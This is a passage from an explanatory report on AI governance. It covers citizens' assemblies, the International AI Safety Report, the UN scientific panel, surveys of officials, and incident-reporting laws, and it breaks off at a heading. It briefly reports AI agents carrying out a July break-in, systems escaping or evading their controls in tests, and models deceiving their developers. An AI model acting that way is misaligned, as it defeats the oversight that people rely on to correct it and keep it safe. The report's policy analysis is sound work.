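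Discussion may change people's minds without giving them new information. Goyal and colleagues used language models to label 6,232 statements from a third event, in which 617 people from 38 American colleges discussed political, climate and economic reforms in 116 small groups. The models scored how far each statement supported the proposal (0 to 2), whether it gave examples or anecdotes, and whether it offered a new idea. Groups whose statements were one point more supportive on average shifted about 1.6 points further toward the proposal on the ten-point scale. Members who said nothing on that topic also shifted, by about 1.2 points. The link was stronger when speakers backed up their views, but new ideas made no detectable difference.

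That last result is only weak evidence against the information-deficit model, which predicts that people change their minds because they learn something. The event had no control group, and participants whom the briefing had already persuaded would both speak in favour and raise their ratings. The labels for speakers' positions are also rough. When four graduate students judged 40 of the statements, all four agreed on only 37.5% of them.

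### Whether the changes last, and whether they spread

The Meta forums surveyed people only before and after the event, so nobody knows whether their new opinions lasted. The best evidence comes from a different subject. In "America in One Room", more than 500 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend discussing five national issues. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) found that participants moved closer together on policy and became much less hostile to the other party, compared with a control group.

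*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports that about a year after a weekend of deliberation, participants differed significantly from the controls in both how they intended to vote and how they actually voted. The researchers attribute this to the weekend having increased participants' interest in politics. But PolicyEd, an educational website, says that participants in the same experiment moderated their views in the short run and eventually went back to their old ones. A weekend on AI might likewise leave people more attentive to the subject without producing lasting agreement.

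Later forums may also achieve less than the early ones if opinions on AI become tied to party identity. *DeliberationBench* notes that deliberation reduces polarization on complicated policy questions, but not on symbolic ones that people tie to their identity. American liberals' and conservatives' fears about AI have been diverging since 2023.

People who do not take part have little reason to change their minds. Someone who reads that 60% of a panel supported a rule learns the panel's conclusion without the two days of discussion that produced it. Even the 2022 forum, with 6,342 participants, had only about 200 per country. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* discusses ways to involve everyone else, such as media coverage and advocates who repeat the participants' reasons. Because the sample resembles the public, its reasons should carry some weight with other people, but the AI forums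 did not test whether they do.

An assembly can still influence policy without changing public opinion, if officials take its advice. The European Commission said the citizens' panel would inform its work on "democratic resilience", which is a weak commitment.

### The case for a global assembly

After AI executives called for slower development in September 2026, the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, proposed putting the question to citizens. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), they argue that the companies cannot simply agree to slow down, because the American and Chinese governments each fear that slowing down would give the other an advantage.

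Landemore and Tang think this race is a stag hunt, though many people describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by defecting whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, hunters who cooperate can catch a stag, which feeds them all for days. If any of them leaves to chase a hare, which is a small but certain meal, the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather share the stag, and chases a hare only if he stops trusting the others to cooperate.

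An example with invented numbers shows why trust matters in such a game. Suppose each country gets 3 if both slow down, 0 if it slows down alone, and 2 if it races, whatever the other does. A country that thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p* can expect 3*p* from slowing down, so it does better to slow down than to race if *p* is above two thirds. With that much assurance about its rival, it has reason to slow down without being forced.

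Landemore and Tang say that assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators inside, but a foreign government has little reason to trust evaluators whom the companies engage and who apply the companies' own risk thresholds. A citizens' assembly that represented humanity's diversity and was independent of companies and governments could be more credible.

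The argument depends on the payoffs. If a government thinks that racing ahead while its rival slows down is worth 4, it should race whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma after all. Assurance that the rival will slow down then makes matters worse, because it makes racing ahead a surer way to win. Which game the governments are playing depends on how dangerous each thinks the race is, and President Trump has called the warnings a hoax. Leaders' views therefore need to converge somewhat before an assembly can help, unless the assembly itself changes their minds.

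Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly, wants international AI governance to include local community assemblies and a global deliberation. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the next round of the United Nations' dialogue on AI governance, and in September it held workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. Frazier (2026) argues in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that such methods are worth considering because demand for regulation has surged, but ordinary polls give only a rough idea of which rules people want and who should make them.

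The 2022 forum recruited thousands of people in 32 countries and 19 languages, which weakens the objection that a global assembly would be too large to organise. But in the 2023 and 2024 forums each country deliberated separately, so Brazilians, for example, did not have to respond to Germans' arguments. Members of a global assembly would have to persuade each other across languages and national interests, and the American and Chinese members would face the same suspicion as their governments.

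Control of the agenda is harder to solve. Independence from companies and governments would remove the most obvious bias, and the Swiss assembly let its members define the main issues themselves, but someone must still choose the experts. In a debate over extinction, organisers could make the danger look negligible by inviting only the sceptics from the 2023 project, or grave by inviting only the concerned group. Inviting both is fairer, but members must then judge a dispute that the experts could not settle themselves.

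Assemblies are also slow. The European panel took three months, and the Swiss participants warned that AI may be developing too fast for politics. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* argues that an assembly is a poor way to diagnose an urgent technical incident but well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will bear for it, where slowness helps. The French Citizens' Convention for Climate, for example, turned a long-term emissions target into concrete proposals.

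Citizens could decide the questions of value and leave the forecasts to specialists. An assembly might, for example, adopt something like Price's aviation standard and rule that no company may run more than a one-in-ten-million risk of ending humanity. Members could agree on that limit without agreeing on how dangerous any existing system is. Regulators would then need an expert estimate of a system's risk to decide whether it met the standard.

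## How scientific assessments for governments handle disagreement

Groups of specialists already assess AI and its risks for governments. The best known group writes the International AI Safety Report, which synthesizes research on what AI can do, what dangers it poses and how to manage them.

### Who decides the text

The governments at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park asked for the *International AI Safety Report* in November 2023. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement that May, to chair it. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025 (UK government, 2024). The second full edition came out in February 2026.

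The rules for dividing the work date from February 2024 and appear in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024).

| Role | Who fills it | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Bengio | Decides the scope, the writers and the final wording |
| Writing group | People the chair appoints | Drafts the text |
| Senior advisers | People the chair appoints | Advise the writers |
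| Expert Advisory Panel | One nominee from each participating government, plus nominees from international organisations | Comments on drafts |
| Secretariat | British government staff | Collects the panel's comments and coordinates edits |

When members of the advisory panel disagree, the chair and secretariat first look for wording that everyone accepts. If they fail, the chair decides. Members then see a near-final version, and anyone who still disagrees may have their view recorded in a footnote or an appendix. The rules also require the writers to state where experts agree, explain where and why they don't, and make no policy recommendations.

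The British government said it drew on the practice of bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). But governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, so any of them can delay a sentence by objecting to it. No government has that power over the AI report. The United States backed the first edition but did not back the second in 2026. Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that American officials commented on drafts of the second edition but "declined to sign the final version". He called the refusal largely symbolic, but said more consensus around the world would be better. Under the IPCC's procedure, an American objection could have delayed the summary or changed it.

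Companies may also comment. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the industry reviewers of the 2026 edition, and the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation among the civil society reviewers. The writers consider these comments and use them "where appropriate".

### Present harms and catastrophes in one document

The contributors to the 2026 edition include people from several sides of the 2023 disputes. Its senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the extinction statement; Arvind Narayanan, who once argued that such warnings distract from present harms; and Alondra Nelson, who with Seth Lazar judged the technical safety agenda inadequate. Carina Prunkl, who with Jess Whittlestone had criticised the labels "near-term" and "long-term", is one of the two lead writers.

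The chapter on risks groups dangers by cause instead of using those labels as headings. Malicious use includes fraud and blackmail as well as biological weapons, and malfunctions include fabricated answers as well as loss of control. The third group, systemic risks, covers effects on jobs and on people's ability to think for themselves. Bengio and colleagues write that some of the risks are already causing documented harm, while others are more uncertain but could be severe.

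The assessment describes each risk according to the strength of the evidence. It says that harm from fraud and from intimate images made without consent is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited. On loss of control, it says that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks" but are improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. The executive summary doesn't rank the risks or put a probability on catastrophe. Readers who care most about fraud and readers who care most about extinction can therefore both accept it without changing their priorities.

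The writers are most open about disagreement when they discuss the future. They consider it plausible that progress will slow or plateau by 2030, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. They illustrate this range with four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
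|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do some tasks that take people hours, but make errors and need a lot of help | Passenger aircraft speeds, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants that can operate a computer and correct some of their own mistakes | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Complete many month-long professional tasks on a computer, with people giving high-level directions | Computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years |
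| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people in cognitive work and revise their own strategies | DNA sequencing between 2000 and 2020 |

The OECD describes all four scenarios as plausible, without giving odds. It explains how each might happen, such as through falling investment for the first or AI that speeds up AI research for the last, so officials know what to watch for. This approach also lets people who expect a plateau and people who expect superhuman AI endorse the same set of scenarios.

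New evidence soon made part of the range less plausible. The assessment used research published before December 2025, when AI could complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take people about 30 minutes. That length was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, AI would not reach three hours until 2027, but METR's measurement for the Mythos preview passed three hours in May 2026. This result is hard to reconcile with a stall that began right after 2025, though one benchmark can't rule out a later plateau.

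Elsewhere the assessment identifies who disagrees and by how much. It cites a pilot study that asked how likely AI was to soon advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20% and superforecasters 8%. Estimates rose to 18% for a scenario in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. These numbers are more useful than "experts disagree" because they show that neither group thinks the possibility is negligible, and that part of the dispute is about what AI will be able to do.

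Bengio and colleagues also explain why disagreement about the pace of AI adoption matters for policy. Some experts expect companies to adopt AI quickly once they see results, while others think that organisations and regulators need years to adapt. Rules written for fast adoption may come too early if adoption is slow, and rules written for slow adoption may be too weak if it is fast. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the "evidence dilemma": officials who act early may choose measures that don't work, and those who wait may leave people exposed. They conclude that officials need plans for several scenarios, advice that people with very different forecasts can follow.

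### Scientists who sign, and a panel that the United Nations appoints

The International Dialogues on AI Safety produce agreement more directly. Senior scientists from China and the West discuss extreme risks for a few days and then sign a joint statement. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, organises the meetings. The first was in England in 2023, and others followed in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025, according to the Dialogues' *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

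Unlike the International AI Safety Report, the statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety recommend policies. In Beijing, the signatories proposed red lines that AI development should not cross. In Venice, they agreed that highly capable systems were likely in the coming decades and might be imminent. They wanted national safety authorities to sign emergency agreements and make companies register their models, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also calls for research on how to verify safety claims independently.

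The United Nations (UN) panel is the newest of the three bodies. The General Assembly created it in 2025 and appointed 40 experts from all five of the UN's regional groups. They serve for three years as individuals, not as government delegates. They first met in March 2026. After a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, they published the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) in July.

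| | International AI Safety Report | International Dialogues on AI Safety | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the people | The chair appoints the writers, and governments nominate advisers | The organisers | The General Assembly |
| Who settles the text | The chair and writers | The scientists who sign | The 40 members, by broad consensus |
| What it covers | Risks at the frontier of general-purpose AI | Extreme risks | Benefits and risks outside military use |
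| Does it recommend policies? | No | Yes | No |

The panel's mandate is to document both scientific consensus and disagreement. Its report covers both present harms and possible catastrophes, as the International AI Safety Report does, but it covers more present harms. The panel describes translation software for Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that translated "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides". It also warns that the gap between AI's abilities and people's methods of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The panel lists questions it can't yet answer confidently, including whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies, how it will affect jobs, and how much it helps people who want to make biological weapons.

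The report was the starting point for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments, companies, academics and civil society groups in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). The common body of evidence was meant to help them act without first having to agree on it. The panel's next annual report will go to a second dialogue in New York in May 2027, and campaigners also want citizens' assemblies to contribute to these meetings.

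The three bodies have several people in common. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and takes part in the Dialogues. Hinton, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang have attended the Dialogues and are senior advisers to the report. Two other senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, sit on the UN panel. The panel also cites the report's 2026 edition and describes the same evidence dilemma. When the three reach similar conclusions, officials should give their agreement less weight than they would give agreement among three independent bodies.

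### Complaints about scope and membership

The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report discussed bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, but the 2026 edition leaves these out to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI. Critics who feared in 2023 that catastrophic risk would push documented harms aside could cite this change. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the report because careful analysis is most valuable where the science is least certain, and because the UN panel now covers the broader effects.

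This is a reasonable division of labour, like the one the organisers of the Bletchley summit claimed. It also makes agreement easier within each document, because the writers leave readers of both to decide how much attention bias deserves compared with biological weapons.

The UN panel's report doesn't cover autonomous weapons because the General Assembly limited the panel to non-military uses of AI. Its members include experts from the United States, China, Russia and Iran, who might well have struggled to agree on that subject, so the panel's consensus probably depends partly on leaving it out.

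A different objection concerns membership. Nearly all the institutions of the people who wrote the 2026 edition are in Europe or North America, with the Beijing organisation Concordia AI as the clearest exception. The advisory panel is much more varied, with nominees from countries such as Kenya, Nigeria, Indonesia and Brazil, but its members only comment. Bengio and colleagues say they aim for global relevance and caution that risks may take different forms in different regions. In a foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw writes that for India and other developing countries, safety is closely tied to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data.

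Britain's role is also open to question, because the UK owns the copyright and its AI Security Institute provides much of the secretariat. The UK government (2025) presents this as temporary, until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home. The writers respond that they had full discretion over the content.

The Dialogues are selective by design. Safe AI Forum's *Our mission* says the organisers want to reduce catastrophic risks "through shared understanding and collaboration", so someone who thinks those risks are overblown has little reason to attend. IAPS's *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for people who organise such meetings, defends a narrow focus as a way to make them effective at reducing large-scale risks. It concentrates on events that address catastrophic risks from AI that pursues the wrong goals and that include participants from at least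 American and Chinese institutions. Selection makes sense for that purpose. Two governments that distrust each other may learn something when leading scientists from both countries sign the same statement, but the signatures are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

### Did anyone change their mind?

Participants may agree on a joint text because the organisers chose people who already agreed, because the writers found wording that people with different beliefs could accept, or because some participants changed their beliefs. Only the last is convergence of estimates, but the published text looks much the same in all three cases.

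Much of the agreement in the Dialogues comes from who takes part. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Yao as a signatory in Oxford, Beijing and Venice, and Hinton in Beijing and Venice. Noema, the organisers' magazine partner in Venice, called the third meeting's consensus the most substantive so far. Repeated meetings may have built trust and allowed the scientists to agree on more, but people who disliked the earlier statements may also have stayed away.

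The agreement in the other two bodies owes more to wording, as both acknowledge. The UN panel's disclaimer says that the text represents a broad consensus and that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The International AI Safety Report goes further, stating that its text doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair or of any particular writer or adviser.

Readers cannot learn from either disclaimer which points are contested or by whom. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested a more informative procedure, in which an advisory council would add dissenting opinions as footnotes and could change the wording by a two-thirds majority. The footnotes would show officials which points are disputed. Voting on the wording would add political support, but it would also let council members soften findings their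 governments dislike.

The subject matter also helps, because an assessment that sticks to published evidence deals largely with today's AI, which was not the main source of disagreement in the debates that Koçak and colleagues studied. When the writers discuss the future, they offer four scenarios.

To find out whether contributors changed their minds, researchers would have to question them privately before and after the work. No such study appears to exist for any of the three bodies. No one seems to have measured what officials believed before and after reading an assessment either, although advisers to the International AI Safety Report are supposed to promote its findings in their own countries. The nearest evidence is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, which left most of the disagreement in place. Writing a joint report gives people a stronger reason to compromise on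 wording than that project did, but no stronger reason to revise their probability estimates.

A study of this kind would be cheap. Researchers could ask the hundred or so contributors a few questions at the start and end of each edition, and ask the same questions of experts who declined an invitation to contribute. They could then see whether contributors' views moved closer together, and whether the experts who joined already differed from those who declined.

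### Telling the public that scientists agree

Assessments might also influence people who never read them but hear that scientists have reached a consensus. Researchers have tested this mostly on climate change. In 2015, Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed that perceived agreement among scientists is a "gateway" belief, meaning that people who learn that nearly all climate scientists agree become more convinced that climate change is real and caused by humans, then worry about it more, and then support action against it.

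The largest international test supports the first steps of this sequence better than the last. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), Većkalov and colleagues told some of their 10,527 participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Participants' estimates of this agreement became more accurate by almost half a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Their own beliefs about climate change shifted by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations. The effect on worry was about 0.05 and could have been due to chance, and the message had no direct effect on support for public action. Adding that 88% of the scientists consider climate change a crisis worked no better.

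The message about scientific consensus had more effect on people who had underestimated the agreement among climate scientists, including people on the political right and those with less trust in the scientists. So a true statement about consensus can correct a mistaken belief without driving political groups apart, but it does little to change what people want done.

There seems to be no comparable published experiment on AI. Hoes and Gilardi showed their participants headlines that described dangers without mentioning how many experts believed in them. The climate message also depends on near-unanimity about something that has already happened, and surveys of AI researchers find no such agreement about extinction. In AI Impacts' latest survey, half of the respondents saw at least a one-in-ten chance of extinction or similar disempowerment and the other half saw less, so campaigners on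 either side could truthfully cite it. The respondents agreed more about giving safety research a higher priority, and a message about that would be the closest honest equivalent of the climate message.

In a 2020 review of experiments on how people react to scientific uncertainty, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that telling an audience that experts disagree tended to have negative effects, for instance on trust or belief, whereas giving a range or a margin of error had neutral or positive ones. In experiments published the same year, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues gave people figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration. A numerical range barely reduced trust in the figures or their source, and a vague verbal statement that the number was uncertain reduced it somewhat more.

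Those experiments concerned quantities that statisticians can measure, and people may react differently to a forecast about a technology that doesn't exist yet. If the results carry over, an assessment should lose less trust by saying "forecasters put the chance between 8% and 20%" than by saying "experts disagree". The range would also give readers more information, because many people who hear only that experts disagree may conclude that half of them see no danger.

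## What officials believe, and whether laws have waited for agreement

Scientists write their assessments for officials, but researchers have surveyed officials about AI much less often than they have surveyed the public or AI experts. The existing surveys of officials are small, and few include questions about catastrophic risk.

### What officials have told pollsters

In the largest surveys, one research team questioned 524 American local elected officials in April and May 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. ChatGPT was released between the two rounds. The officials expected AI to increase surveillance, false information and political polarization, but also to bring innovation and better infrastructure. Many felt they knew too little to make decisions about AI. Most supported government oversight. Democrats supported it more strongly in both years, but Republicans moved to majority support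 between the rounds. That shift is consistent with a shared event bringing officials closer together on policy, though the surveys cannot show that ChatGPT caused it.

State legislators who answered a 2021 survey agreed more about AI's risks than about how to regulate it. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 legislators that December and received 129 replies, about 2%. Of the respondents, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI at once than to wait, and the parties did not differ clearly. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. But 67% of the Democrats wanted formal regulation, compared with 38% of the Republicans, who mostly preferred looser oversight.

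No proper poll of Congress on AI risk seems to exist. The nearest substitute is NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, for which the journalist Anusha Mathur sorted 256 members in 2026 by their public statements and bills. She classed nearly 70% of the Republicans as generally positive about AI and nearly 60% of the Democrats as generally critical. Fewer than 15% of each party took the other party's usual view. Mathur admits her method was subjective. When she asked members to check her labels, staff for about a dozen Democrats objected to "critical", and she changed those members to "mixed". Her database therefore records the positions members want to be known for, which may differ from what they believe.

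Members of Congress also mean different things by AI risk. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, reports that one Republican at a House roundtable in April 2026 feared that AI systems might stop American forces from taking lethal action because a model had judged it immoral. He was worried about losing control of AI, but not in the sense that most safety researchers have in mind.

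The older British evidence comes from a YouGov survey described in Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), in which 44% of members of parliament felt optimistic about AI and 23% felt they understood what it would mean for citizens. Only 6% thought existing regulators had the skills to govern it, according to UK Tech News' *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023). The survey, which reached 108 members, measured their confidence rather than their estimates of danger, so it can't show how far their views of the danger are from those of experts.

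### A survey that asked for probabilities

Only one survey gives officials' probabilities for the worst outcomes. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 American national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Most were current or former government staff, including former under secretaries and retired generals.

The median respondent put the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years at 33%. Answers varied widely, with the middle half running from 15% to 75%. Respondents were much less worried about mass death. One in four put the chance of AI causing a global catastrophe by 2050 at 10% or more. The survey's web summary, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10 million people.

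Since 87% had put the chance of AI operating outside human control at 10% or more, a majority must have thought that people could lose control of AI without millions dying. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project reasoned similarly.

The survey also asked how much risk of catastrophe each person would accept. Of those who answered both questions, 61% put the actual risk at or above their own limit. Respondents disagreed sharply about the limit, but they broadly agreed that AI needs guardrails and doubted that institutions could provide them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest that the more urgent question may be which actions to forbid regardless of the odds, a question that does not require agreement on a probability.

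The sample limits these results. The researchers invited 350 people through professional networks and respondents' suggestions, so people who already worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, funded the work. Mauro, one of the researchers, points out in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the survey also closed just before news broke of the July break-in by OpenAI's agents.

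### How well officials know their voters

Officials might be slow to act on AI because they misjudge what voters want. Nobody seems to have tested this by asking officials to guess public opinion on AI and comparing the guesses with polls.

Research on other subjects suggests that officials would often misjudge what the public thinks about AI. American politicians tend to think their constituents are more conservative than they really are. Foreign policy leaders consistently underestimated public support for global engagement in paired surveys from 2004 to 2024. One cause, according to *Understanding and Reducing Biases in Elite Beliefs About the Electorate* (Pereira, 2021), is that legislators project their own preferences onto voters. Another is that they hear from some groups of constituents much more than from others. Furnas and LaPira (2024), in *The people think what I think*, found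 that unelected insiders such as lobbyists, civil servants and journalists also assume the public shares their opinions. If the same holds for AI, an official who is enthusiastic about the technology will tend to underestimate voters' fears.

Formal consultations could correct such mistakes, but few people take part in them. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examined how Australia, Colombia and the United States invited comments on AI policy. In each country, fewer than 1% of people responded, and the government showed little sign of using the responses.

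Officials may know what voters want and have reasons to refuse it, so a gap between voters and governments does not by itself prove misjudgment. *Brits Want to Ban 'Smarter Than Human' AI* (Perrigo, 2025) reports a poll in which the British public wanted far stricter rules than its government did. Ten months later, a British minister told parliament that superintelligence was a matter of "considerable debate and uncertainty" but that its possibility "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). A government can hold that view and still decline to legislate.

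### Agreement on the measure without agreement on the reason

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term "incompletely theorized agreement" in the 1990s, mainly to explain how judges work. Judges who disagree about what free speech is for can still agree that a particular protester should go free, and they can decide the case without settling the deeper theory. Citizens also agree on laws for different reasons. Some people want to protect endangered species because they think nature has value in itself, and others because a rare plant might yield a medicine, but both groups can vote for the same law.

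Sunstein contrasted this with cases where people accept a grand principle but disagree about what it requires. Nearly everyone supports equality, for instance, but many would disagree about a particular hiring quota. Officials can act on the first kind of agreement, while the second may give them very little guidance.

Stix and Maas proposed the first kind of agreement for AI. They say it suits disputes in which people cannot expect to resolve the underlying disagreement soon but share a practical problem that needs attention now. One of their precedents is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in the discussions around it, recalled that its supporters agreed on the rights as long as nobody asked them why.

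They name four areas in which the two AI communities could cooperate: norms for publishing research that others might misuse, rules for military AI, protection of public debate from AI-made falsehoods, and limits on the use of AI to manipulate or control citizens. Both communities want the same limits on manipulation and control, but for different reasons. People concerned with near-term harms object to companies and governments steering people's behaviour today, while people concerned with the distant future fear that one generation could use such tools to fix its values in place indefinitely.

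Stix and Maas acknowledge that the approach has drawbacks. If people settle quickly on one policy, they may cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to prefer a better policy. Calling for such an agreement also assumes that AI policy is urgent, which some people deny. A careless agreement can also become the second kind Sunstein described, a promise of "responsible AI" that commits nobody to anything.

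### Incident reporting as an example

People with different concerns about AI could support the same law, such as one requiring companies to report serious AI failures to a public office. A civil rights lawyer might want it because rejected job applicants rarely learn that software turned them down, so a pattern of discrimination stays hidden until someone collects the cases. A safety researcher might want it because small failures often precede large ones, and a company whose system escaped during a test has reasons to keep quiet.

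A lawyer may think extinction by AI is a fantasy, and a researcher may think biased hiring is a minor problem by comparison. Neither has to persuade the other, because both need reporting rules that define an incident, set a deadline, assign an office to read the reports and penalize failure to report. The reports would also provide evidence of how often systems fail in each way, which might eventually help with their factual dispute.

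The European Union (EU) and California both require incident reporting by law, but they define an incident very differently.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems and of the most powerful general-purpose models | Developers of the most powerful models |
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | Mainly stolen models or loss of control that lead to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer |
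| Usual deadline | 15 days for high-risk systems, less for the gravest cases | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

A hiring tool that unlawfully rejects women could be a reportable incident under the European definition, because it breaches fundamental rights, but it is not one under the Californian definition. The lawyer therefore gains much from the European law and almost nothing from the Californian one, although campaigners could describe both as "incident reporting". California's law may disappoint the researcher too, because the July break-in did not physically injure anyone, and the reporting duty may not cover such a case unless it meets the narrow test for deception.

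### When someone has to divide the money

Critics object that such agreements postpone the dispute until officials must divide money or decide which offenders to pursue. Stix and Maas nearly concede this when they call the agreements "brittle" because nobody has worked out in advance where the agreement ends.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the difficulty. Suppose the reporting office receives 1,000 reports a year and has staff to investigate 100. Of the reports, 950 concern discrimination and similar harms, and 50 concern systems that evaded their controls. The safety researcher believes that each investigation of an evasion lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill a million people by one in 100,000. On that estimate, each investigation saves ten lives on average, and the office should investigate all 50 evasions. A sceptic whose estimate is 200 times lower, roughly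 the gap between the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's project, expects 20 such investigations to save one life. The sceptic may well prefer to spend the time on applicants who were actually denied jobs.

So the disagreement about probabilities returns once the office sets its priorities. Legislators can still settle those priorities by bargaining, for example by reserving half the budget for each kind of case. Neither side would consider that split correct, but parliaments divide budgets between people with incompatible priorities every year. The bargain is less stable than a shared theory, because each side has a reason to reopen it whenever the budget shrinks or its own cause seems more urgent.

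There is some evidence that agreement on AI laws has weakened in American state legislatures. In 2019, Illinois required employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews, and both parties supported the bill. Two years later, legislators proposed that employers who relied solely on AI to choose people for in-person interviews should report the race of applicants and hires. The proposal, which had no enforcement provisions, passed, but a small group of Republicans voted against it, some because they thought the reporting would burden small businesses.

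Idaho's legislators debated a bill on software that predicts whether defendants will misbehave before trial. They disagreed over a requirement to prove the tools free of bias. The sponsor dropped it but kept the requirement for openness, and the House and Senate passed the bill with support from both parties.

Jacobson and colleagues call this kind of agreement a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans may accept a light rule because it imposes little burden and makes the use of AI look legitimate. Democrats may accept it as a first step toward something stricter, and the agreement ends when someone tries to pass the stricter rule.

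These cases involve disagreement between left and right, not between people concerned with near-term risk and those concerned with catastrophic risk. The researchers studied only bills that became law, so their work can't show how many others failed for lack of agreement. They also found that Colorado passed rules on insurers' use of AI in 2021 on a party-line vote, because the Democrats had enough votes to do so without agreement between the parties.

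### The EU put both kinds of risk in one law

The EU's AI Act is a direct test of the strong form of the claim that sound policy needs shared estimates of risk, because it covers both near-term harms and the dangers of the most powerful models.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a product safety law. The proposal banned a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by public authorities, and imposed duties on high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT. The European Parliament added some in June 2023, after ChatGPT had become famous.

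Governments then disagreed about whether those models needed binding rules. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct, partly to protect young European companies. Members of Parliament and governments also disagreed about how far police could use facial recognition. Negotiators settled both disputes in December 2023 after about three days of talks. The following March, Parliament approved the Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

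The negotiators agreed on a threshold without ever agreeing on how likely a catastrophe was. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, and developers of such models have extra duties to test for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act's preamble lists dangers these models might pose, including biological weapons, loss of human control, models that copy themselves, discrimination, disinformation and harm to privacy. The list includes concerns from both sides of the 2023 quarrel, and the preamble doesn't rank them or estimate how likely they are.

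EU lawmakers agreed on the text of the AI Act in the course of passing it, but they never agreed about the risks. The law could pass without that agreement partly because EU procedure lets most governments and a majority of Parliament adopt such a law over the objections of a few states. The European elections in June 2024 also gave everyone a deadline.

The weak form of the claim, that shared understanding makes policy more durable, is harder to judge here. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). One official reason was that companies still lacked technical standards to follow. The EU also faced pressure from industry and from fears that Europe was falling behind economically.

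The amendment delayed the Act's rules on discrimination and similar harms, even though those harms are better documented than the dangers of general-purpose models. The duties on those models, whose dangers experts dispute far more, had already taken effect in August 2025. This suggests that shared understanding does not make rules durable. The same amendment added bans, from 2 December 2026, on AI-made intimate images without consent and on AI-made images of child sexual abuse. Few people dispute that such images are harmful, and the bans need little technical preparation.

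### California failed once and then passed a narrower law

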